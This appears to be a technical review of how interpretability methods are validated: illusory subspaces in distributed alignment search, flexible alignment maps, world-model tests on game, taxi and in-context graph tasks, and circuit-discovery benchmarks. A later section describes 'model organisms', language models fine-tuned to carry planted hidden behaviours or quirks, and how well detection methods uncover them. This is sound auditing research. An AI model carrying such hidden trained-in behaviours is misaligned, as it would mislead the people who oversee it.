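Distributed alignment search finds directions by their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that editing such a direction can have the intended effect even if the network never uses it in an ordinary run.

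To swap the value along a direction v, where v has length 1, one changes the activations b of the base run to

b′ = b + (p_a − p_b)v.

Here p_a and p_b are the lengths of the source and base activations along v. In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal value differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The vertical value would affect the output, but it is zero for every real input. The source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (−1, 0).

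An edit along the horizontal axis moves the base to (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. An edit along the vertical axis changes nothing, because both inputs are already zero on that axis. But an edit along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, moves the base to (0, 1). This edit turns the horizontal difference between the two inputs into a vertical change, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues built a network with three hidden units in which an edit gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore copies its input through the third unit. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, a swap along the diagonal of the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct answer for a swap of the input,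 and the same edit gives the correct answer for every pair of inputs. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. The change in output comes from the second unit, which is zero in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task from the previous section. To answer correctly, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Flipping this information should make it answer with the repeated name. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass this information through the residual stream, and that the feed-forward layer in the same part of the network contributes almost nothing. They searched for one direction in the residual stream and one in the feed-forward layer.

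The researchers measured what percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the right name an edit removed. If the figure is above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average. As a check, they removed from each direction the part that later components don't read, then repeated the edit with what remained.

| Edit | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
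| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, while the one in the feed-forward layer loses most of it. Replacing all of the feed-forward layer's activations slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. Most tellingly, Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Because such a direction exists whatever the layer has learned, finding one is poor evidence about what the layer does.

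Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. They applied the removal check to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the real pathway. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Using only the second part, they got an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the real pathway fails the check.

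That result depends on a choice of scale. The formula for the swap assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case, but if we rescale the vector and repeat the swap, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the check. The idle diagonal also passes, because only one direction in this network reaches the output. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, and both it and the third unit fail. So the check can't separate the two pathways in the toy network whether or not we rescale. It is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions in the feed-forward layer can affect what follows.

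The reply is more persuasive about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The edit in the feed-forward layer flipped 4.2 per cent of the answers, in a task where the model is right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues regard this as finding nothing. They also point out that a tiny change can look like a large fall in preference. If the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference has gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7 per cent fall is still a lot for one component, since several usually contribute to a signal and three like this one could flip the answer.

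Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed its completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" to a different city. Wu and colleagues note that the search for each direction used a single pair of facts, so it could succeed by finding any direction that brings in the answer from the source. Success therefore reveals little about how the model recalls facts.

The underlying disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. If we rotate the coordinates of the toy network's hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the real pathway and the third unit is no longer special. Makelov and colleagues concede this, but reply that in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream, and that different components seem to do different jobs. Wu and colleagues see the same geometry as an ordinary fact about distributed representations, and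 think an interpretability method ought to find it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats the dispute as one about aims, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful for prediction and control wherever it comes from. But if the aim is to learn what the network does when nobody edits it, the toy network is a counterexample, because every swap gets a perfect score through a unit that is otherwise always zero. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the edit. Researchers made the Othello edits there, which is somewhat reassuring.

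### Maps that supply the answer

An interchange intervention along a learned direction converts the activations to new coordinates, replaces some of those coordinates with the ones from the source run, and converts back. The conversion is called an alignment map, and in distributed alignment search it is a rotation. A network might not store its variables along straight lines, so one could allow nonlinear maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

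The addition algorithm from the start of the report helps explain why. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping S = x + y should give 12. Suppose every input produces different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from them. The map can then assign one coordinate to S and use the others for everything else. After the swap, the coordinates hold S = 9 from the source and everything else from the base. The map only has to convert them back into some activation vector for which the network outputs 12. The map has then done the addition, and the network may add the numbers in some other way.

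The proof needs five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct, and every output must be reachable from some activation vector at each layer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models.

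The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training on limited examples could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained curved maps of increasing complexity and scored them on new examples. One task was to judge whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. For a small network with random weights, the most complex map achieved over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. In the trained network, rotations had worked less well in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables, but this difference vanished with curved maps.

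On the indirect-object task, they tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm that stores the order of the names. A curved map reached 100 per cent in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem's last condition doesn't hold here, but the maps fitted anyway.

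Restricting the map to rotations blocks this. For the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The simplest curved maps also fitted perfectly only once the model was partly trained. A fit is therefore better evidence when the map is simple, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple it must be. If the map is too restricted, researchers will miss variables that the network stores along curves. Rotations also don't exclude every false result, since the idle pathways that Makelov and colleagues described lay along straight lines.

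When the state is known, researchers can also restrict the search by choosing the directions without using the outputs. The Othello researchers did this by taking their directions from probes. Because such a search doesn't use the correct moves, it can't build them into the map.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

Researchers judge many edits by the next token alone, but different states of the world often allow the same next token. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that always gives all seven columns equal probability stores nothing about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of states.

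Vafa and colleagues' tests use longer continuations. Suppose two boards are identical except that column 3 has room for one more disc on the first and two more on the second. A disc in column 3 is a legal next move on both, but two in a row are legal only on the second. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about systems with a finite number of states, if two states are really different, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. They call the shortest such continuations for a pair of states the boundary.

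Two tests use the boundary. The distinction test takes two token sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that actually separates the states. The program that allows every move has a recall of zero because it never rejects anything. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should accept exactly the same continuations after both, so any boundary it draws between them is an error. The program passes this test, so both tests are needed.

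A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers have to set a threshold below which a token counts as rejected. The scores may depend on the threshold, and Vafa and colleagues tried several values.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real journeys, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

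By the usual standards the models did very well. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed to read the current location from their activations. But the compression and distinction tests showed that the models were far from recovering the map. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best explained a model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours, although a driver who knew the streets could have found another way. This result is especially convincing because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on how one draws the map.

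Vafa and colleagues report that language models trained on Othello and logic puzzles can also do well on some tasks even when they are far from the true world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other researchers then tested how models handle new tasks. They repeatedly fit a model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world and examined how it extrapolated. If a model of planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, for example, it should tend to extrapolate with functions that obey Newton's laws. If an Othello model has learned the board, it should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same position. But the Othello models tended to recover only enough of the board to find the next legal moves.

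People who think networks learn world models can accept much of this, because the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg already allows for approximation and shortcuts. On that view, successful edits show that a network sometimes relies on its world model, and incoherent behaviour shows that it doesn't always do so. These findings are compatible because editing one disc tests whether a stored fact affects the next move, while the compression and distinction tests cover everything the network would accept afterwards.

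However, if this defence lets any amount of incoherence count as a shortcut, the claim that a network has a world model predicts very little about what the network will do in a new situation. A defender should therefore say in advance which behaviour the world model controls. For Othello, the edits support the claim that it controls which next moves the network predicts as legal. For the taxi models, nobody could have inferred from the probes and the legal turns that the models would fail when they had to take a detour.

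### Controls that a known state allows

When the correct answer is known for every state, researchers can check much more than whether the intended edit worked. For example, they can repeat the whole procedure, including the search for directions, on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, as it did with Sutter and colleagues' curved maps, success on the trained network is little evidence that the edit worked for the right reason.

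A fully random network won't expose every problem. An idle pathway has an effect only because later layers have learned to respond to it, and the layers of a random network have not. The search might therefore fail there, making the edit look sound. Makelov and colleagues avoided this by randomising only the feed-forward layer and leaving the rest of GPT-2 unchanged. It makes sense to do both, since the fully random network tests the search procedure and the partly random one tests whether a particular component matters.

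As another control, researchers can train an alignment map to match a scrambled version of the algorithm, such as one with BAC and CBA swapped in the list of correct answers. A map that fits the scrambled algorithm as well as the real one is too flexible to show which one the model uses. Hewitt and Liang use randomised labels as a similar control for probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues have already applied the idea to interventions. A simpler version is to insert the wrong state, as Abdullah X did with hidden Markov processes, and check whether the output moves away from the target.

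The most useful targets are those for which rival algorithms give different answers. In the example with three objects, restoring the early activations gives BAC under one algorithm and ABC under the other, while an edit that has no effect leaves BCA. If the altered list had the same parity as the original, both algorithms would have given BAC, and the edit would have seemed to support whichever one the researcher had in mind.

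Finally, the known state determines what an edit should leave unchanged. If an edit swaps A and B in the stored order, C should be where it would have been without the edit, both immediately and after every later move. A short program can compute that position. Checking later moves also follows Vafa and colleagues' recommendation to test longer continuations. But the results need careful interpretation, because the associative algorithm combines moves instead of passing the current order from each position to the next. An edit to the order stored at one position would therefore affect only some of the later outputs, even if the network worked exactly as the researchers believed.

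## Known worlds and planted behaviours inside pretrained language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single game, maze or algorithm, and an intervention that works on one of them may fail on a language model trained on ordinary text. Researchers have tried three ways to use such a pretrained model and still know the right answer. They fine-tune it (train it further) on a synthetic world, describe a synthetic world in its prompt, or fine-tune it to show a behaviour they have chosen.

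### Seven language models on one board

Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on lists of Othello moves. They trained two versions of each model, one starting from its pretrained weights and one without pretraining. After nearly 24 million random games, every version's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

After training on 20,000 random games, six of the seven models pretrained on language made more illegal moves than their counterparts without pretraining. All the models did much worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Even after training on the full set of random games, their error rates on this test were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, whereas they would have been below about 0.2 per cent if the second move were as reliable as the first.

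The main evidence for a learned board is a measure that Yuan and Søgaard call unsupervised grounding. They take the last-layer activations of two models on the same games and look for a matrix W that turns one set into the other:

W* = argmin ‖WF₁ − F₂‖

F₁ and F₂ hold the activations of the two models. In the supervised version, the researchers specify which activations come from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version works without this information. A second network learns to predict which model a vector came from, while W changes to make those predictions fail. The procedure then pairs the vectors that lie closest together and refines W on those pairs. The score is the average cosine similarity after the mapping, and 100 per cent means matched vectors point in the same direction.

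The paper's abstract reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in unsupervised grounding, which its introduction describes as the ability of a model trained only on moves to identify the right positions on a board. The alignment results support a much weaker claim. The unsupervised scores for pairs of models range from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent, and each compares one model with another, not with the board. Two models could be similar because both represent the number of moves played, or because they make similar predictions.

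In all of these pairs, both models also lacked pretraining and had trained on only 20,000 games. A pair can score highly even if neither model has learned the rules well. Bart and Mistral had the highest score, 97.2 per cent on random games, when their top predictions were still illegal 31.7 and 34.4 per cent of the time.

None of these experiments is an intervention. A researcher could change a disc's colour in a fine-tuned language model's internal representation of the board and score the result exactly as with Othello-GPT. Without such a test, the study shows that pretrained models can learn to make legal moves, but not that they use a stored board to do so.

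### A map of words in the prompt

A prompt can set up a synthetic world without changing any weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, place unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a graph, for example a 4 × 4 grid. They take a random walk over the grid and give Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited, but not the grid. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation. If part of the graph runs apple–car–bird–water and the walk has reached "car", the correct next words include "apple" and "bird".

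As the list gets longer, the model's activations come to resemble the graph. Park and colleagues average the activations for each word and plot them along the two directions in which these averages vary most, called the first two principal components. In the later layers, the words form a recognisable grid. To measure the match, the researchers use the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose the graph is apple–car–bird and each activation is a single number. If the words have the values 0, 1 and 2, the two links contribute 1 + 1 = 2. If we swap the values of "car" and "bird", the links contribute 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy therefore means that neighbours in the graph have similar activations. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to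 improve rapidly.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this arrangement. They changed the activations of the last word so that its first two principal components matched those of another word, and left the rest unchanged. If the edit moves the model to the other word's place on the graph, the model should predict one of that word's neighbours next. They tried every other word in 1,000 random prompts.

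| Edit to the last word | Top prediction is a neighbour of the target: ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

Even without an edit, the figures are above zero, partly because two places on a graph can share a neighbour. The edits clearly change the prediction in the right direction. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude only that the components have some causal role.

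Induction heads could also explain the result without a map, by looking up earlier appearances of the current word and copying whatever came next. If the edited components determine which word these heads look for, an edit from "apple" to "sand" would make them copy words that had followed "sand", all of which are correct neighbours. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arditi has argued that such heads fully explain the model's improvement.

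Park and colleagues had compared the model with two simple copying rules. One succeeds as soon as a word has appeared once, and the other needs two appearances. With n words, the chance that a given word has appeared in a list of length l is about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ,

which is 87 per cent for 50 words and a list of 100. Llama's accuracy followed neither rule, since it rose slowly at first and then much faster. This excludes those two rules but not heads that need more repetitions before they have much effect.

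The shape of the activations also doesn't establish that a separate process infers the graph. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) derives the same geometry from a general bias in language models towards representations that change little from one neighbour to the next. On that account, the bias alone can make a graph appear in the activations.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by running Llama on two prompts that ended in the same word, one based on a grid and the other on a ring. They then copied the final activation vector from the grid run into the ring run. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for grid neighbours. It even raised the scores of neighbours whose links to the current word had never appeared in the ring prompt. The researchers take this as evidence against simple copying, but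 those links could have appeared in the grid prompt. Induction heads may have copied them during the grid run, in which case the transplanted vector would already contain the prediction.

Their other edit is more informative. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many prompts and added this vector, multiplied by 5, to the activations on new ring prompts. The vector closed 45 per cent of the gap between the two preferences, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. A single vector used for all words can't easily contain a separate list of neighbours for each. However, the vector had much less effect on links missing from the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably combines copying with some representation of the whole graph.

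Even if the map is real, the model may use it only in a narrow setting. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models continued a walk well when it began their own reply. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens, although the map in their activations was just as clear.

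In another test, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The best results were about 40 per cent on a 4 × 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt instead gave each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Editing the map might therefore have no effect on such a task, even if the researcher had located it correctly.

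### One story and three possible drinks

Stories allow a more specific test because a researcher can compute the result of swapping an intermediate step. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), two characters each fill a container, and the model answers a question about what one of them believes. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the correct answer is coffee.

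Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers in three steps:

1. It numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance, so Carla, the cup and coffee are all number 2 of their kind.
2. It finds the drink that belongs with character 2 and container 2, and stores a pointer to it, "drink 2".
3. It follows the pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same. The answer is now tea, and the pointer is "drink 1". The algorithm predicts what should happen if we bring a value from the second story into the first:

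| Value brought in from the second story | Answer in the first story |
|---|---|
| None | Coffee |
| The pointer, "drink 1" | Beer |
| The retrieved word | Tea |

The researchers replaced the whole activation vector at the last position in Llama-3-70B, one layer at a time. Replacing it at any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced the equivalent of "beer". Replacing it after layer 56 produced the equivalent of "tea" in all 80 stories. The model therefore seems to hold a pointer at the last position first, then retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

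"Beer" is an unusually useful result because it is the wrong answer in both stories. An edit that only carried over the answer, as could happen in the France and Germany example, would produce "tea". Replacing the entire vector also avoids the problem of flexible maps that supply the answer themselves. The researchers also used the expected outputs to search for smaller subspaces, but the result doesn't depend on that search.

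But with only two drinks, the edit can't show whether the pointer contains "drink 1" or "the other drink", because both lead to beer. A story with three characters could distinguish them. Prakash and colleagues also used only stories that the model already answered correctly, most of them built from a fixed template, though they report similar results on a separate dataset.

The story determines what Carla believes, but the prediction that swapping a pointer should give "beer" comes from the proposed algorithm. That algorithm is a hypothesis that the edit supports, whereas a compiled network follows its program by construction.

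Another experiment shows that an edit can miss information that is present. Some prompts add a sentence stating whether one character can see the other. If Carla can't see Bob, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his bottle. The researchers replaced activations with those from a prompt in which she can see him, which should change the answer to the drink. Replacing the activations for the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those for the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, only replacing both together worked.

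Prakash and colleagues explain this with two copies of the same label. One copy stays with the sentence, the other moves to the question, and the model retrieves information only if the two copies match. Editing only one copy breaks the match. A researcher who had edited only one location at a time in layers 24 to 31 might have concluded that those layers had nothing to do with who could see whom.

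These experiments resemble the one in which Hakim and Masanam ran Pangu-Weather from an idealised atmosphere. In both, researchers leave the weights unchanged and choose a situation whose consequences they can work out. The right answer is more exact for the prompts, since a word either is or isn't a neighbour, while theory predicted only the general development of the weather. But researchers can directly set the pressures, temperatures and winds that a weather network receives to any values they like, whereas a language model has to reconstruct the state from a description in the prompt. A wrong answer after an edit may come from a poor reconstruction, from a reconstruction that the model doesn't use, or from the edit itself.

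A language model's prior knowledge can also interfere with the described world. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the usual order, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. Hakim and Masanam could subtract Pangu-Weather's own tendencies at every step, but there is no comparable correction for the ordinary meanings of the days' names in a language model.

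### Traces of narrow training

The remaining approach is to plant a behaviour in a language model. Researchers fine-tune the model to behave in some unusual way, such as giving risky financial advice or stating false claims about baking as fact. The resulting model is called a model organism. They then test whether an interpretability method can discover the behaviour. Because they chose the behaviour, they can check whether the method's answer is correct.

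Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many of these tests are too easy. They studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each one, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ),

where hⱼ is the original model's middle-layer activation at position j and h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's. They did this only for the first five tokens, where the text has barely begun. One would expect little sign there of what the fine-tuning was about.

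Yet the differences were easy to interpret. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they decoded into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to increase returns. A language model with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details.

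Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every fine-tuning example concerned the same subject and the model could learn to represent that subject all the time. Removing the constant difference made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

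### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

A weaker trace might just reflect a weaker behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this across 61 models, each trained to show one of three harmless quirks. Some accept eight false facts about baking cakes, some favour Italian dishes when discussing food, and some bring up submarines when discussing military subjects. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, with almost all within six percentage points of a common reference model.

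They used seven training techniques. Two train on example conversations, and two on invented documents, such as news articles, that contain the quirk indirectly. Two more use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Each of these three methods has one version with unrelated data mixed in and one without. The seventh technique, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of the base model's original training with part of the data changed to contain the quirk. This is meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident.

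The researchers also made 96 distilled models, each by training a clean model (the student) on the answers of a model that already had the quirk (the teacher). The teacher and student always had different base models, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits through hidden signals in the teacher's output.

They tested detection with four methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

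| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average over trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher with added DPO | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

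Since the models showed their quirks at similar rates, these differences mostly reflect how the researchers planted the quirks. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual fine-tuning data causes a change in the model separate from the quirk. A distilled student wouldn't inherit that change because it learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers.

In the other results, the technique that left the clearest trace depended on the quirk and sometimes on the base model. Integrated DPO scored at or near the bottom for every quirk with activation oracles and steering, but not with every other method. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had found so effective, made quirks clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Retraining with the data in a different order usually changed the scores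 very little, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the large differences. However, the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk, and all their models are small, with about a billion parameters.

Detection also worked best when the method could compare a model with the version from before the behaviour was planted. Researchers have that version for a model organism, but they may not have a version of an ordinary language model without the behaviour.

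Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planted models also differ in how much the training damages everything else. They re-examined 80 models from a collection called Pando, each trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. The models kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 47 per cent of its score for how natural its written reasoning looked.

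When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with DPO, the models regained much of the general ability they had lost. The models that improved most also tended to be those whose rules became easier to recover with the logit lens, a method that converts intermediate activations directly into words. Similarly, across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens did better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

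This seems to conflict with the idea that unnatural training makes a quirk easier to find. The 19 models are weak evidence because they cover three different quirks, and one quirk could be both easy to read and gentle to train. The Pando comparison is stronger evidence because each rule appears in both versions. A likely explanation is that unnatural training can leave an obvious trace of its subject but can also damage the model so much that a method has less meaningful activity to read.

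### Knowing the target of the training

Researchers know what they trained each of these models to do, but they don't know of any world state that the model must represent, and they don't know which components produce the behaviour. The *Lottery* results are evidence that the training target doesn't determine what happens inside the model, because the same detection methods gave very different results on models that showed the same quirk at nearly the same rate.

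Suppose someone finds a direction in the activations that decodes as "Italian" and removes it from a model with the food quirk. If the model then recommends fewer Italian dishes, the direction is probably related to the quirk, but we don't know exactly how many it should still recommend. The original model also recommends Italian food sometimes, so it offers a rough reference. But fine-tuning may have changed other things too, so even removing the quirk perfectly might not reproduce the original model's answers. The direction might also carry the model's general knowledge of Italian food. Removing it would then reduce the recommendations without isolating what the training added.

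Pando comes closer to a computable answer because its planted rules are decision trees. For example, a simple rule might be to buy a car if it is cheap, and otherwise only if its mileage is low. The answer for an expensive car with high mileage should then be "no". If a researcher could edit the model's record of the price from "expensive" to "cheap", the answer should change to "yes". However, the training rewarded only correct answers to written descriptions, so the model didn't have to keep a separate record of the price or check the price before the mileage. If the answer stayed "no", the researcher couldn't tell whether the edit had missed the record or no such record existed.

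## What carries over to natural language and what does not

Experiments on games and planted circuits can show how networks represent things, how competing methods rank, or whether a single method works. The broadest findings about representations have held up well in language models so far, while rankings of methods have held up only in part. A method's failure on a small network predicts failure on a large one only if the large network shares whatever caused the failure.

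### Findings about representations

In the testbeds, networks often store facts along straight directions in their activations, and edits along those directions change the output roughly as expected. The same is true of some language models, including those in which Balcells and colleagues edited belief states. The best layers to edit are less consistent. Edits worked best in the middle layers of the Othello and chess networks, but in the last third of the layers in those language models.

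An algorithm that seems obvious for a task may not carry over at all. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) proposes an algorithm for each of several language tasks and scores edits to its variables by interchange intervention accuracy. One variable is the carry in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1. In 13 + 25, the carry is 0. If we replace the first sum's carry with the second's, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Copying the second sum's answer instead would give 38.

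Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a public competition based on MIB and the original baselines. With distributed alignment search, edits to the carry gave the expected output 65 per cent of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 35 per cent in Gemma-2 (2 billion). Edits to a variable for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question succeeded 91 and 93 per cent of the time, so the search can work well in these models. The scores for the carry may be low because the models don't add the way people do on paper, or because they store the carry in a form that the search misses.

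### Rankings of circuit-discovery methods

MIB also ranks methods for finding circuits, both on language models and on a planted network from InterpBench that identifies indirect objects. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and the tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Not every model is good enough at every task, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task.

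On the planted network, the score is the area under the curve for telling true connections from false ones, as in Gupta and colleagues' own tests. The language models have no known true circuit, so MIB measures faithfulness instead:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is how strongly the full network prefers the right answer to the answer for a paired prompt. Replacing everything outside the circuit C with its values from the paired prompt gives the preference m(C), and replacing everything gives m(∅). If m(N) = 4, m(C) = 2 and m(∅) = −4, the faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

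MIB calculates f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network, and summarises the results with two measures. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The two can rank circuits differently because a circuit can outperform the full network by leaving out components that favour the wrong answer. If m(C) rises to 6 in the example, f is 1.25, and the extra 0.25 improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

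The table below compares four versions of Edge Attribution Patching (EAP). Plain EAP estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from the paired prompt, and mean EAP uses an average value instead. The other two versions use integrated gradients, one between two activations and the other between two inputs. The last two columns count the language-model results that match the planted network's order, tie, or reverse it.

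| Order on the planted network | Scores there | By CMD: agree / tie / reverse | By CPR: agree / tie / reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version above random | 0.71 to 0.81, against 0.44 | 11 / 0 / 0 | No random score |
| Integrated gradients (activations) above plain EAP | 0.81, 0.73 | 5 / 3 / 3 | 7 / 0 / 4 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) above integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.81, 0.71 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 9 |
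| Plain EAP above integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.73, 0.71 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 11 |
| Mean EAP above plain EAP | 0.78, 0.73 | 0 / 0 / 11 | 2 / 0 / 9 |

All four versions beat random selection both on the planted network and in the language models, but their order on the planted network is a poor guide to their order in the models. The advantage of integrated gradients over activations, which Gupta and colleagues had also found on their 16 networks, depends on the task. For indirect objects, the planted network's task, the advantage holds in all four language models by CPR, but in only two by CMD, with ties in the other two. For Llama's multiple-choice and science questions, plain EAP does better on both measures. A ranking may therefore carry over more readily to a larger model doing the same task than to a different task. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one planted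 network and some of the differences are as small as 0.01.

The comparison changes the score as well as the network. On the planted network, the score checks both versions against the same list of true connections. MIB tests circuits in language models by replacing activations with values from the paired prompt. Plain EAP estimates the effect of that replacement, while mean EAP estimates the effect of a different one, so the test may favour plain EAP. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing the kind of replacement used to calculate faithfulness can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

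Faithfulness scores can also be higher for the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method on InterpBench with 30 random seeds per task and found that this sometimes happened even when both circuits had the same size and came from the same method. So where the results from the planted network and the language models disagree, the language-model result may be wrong.

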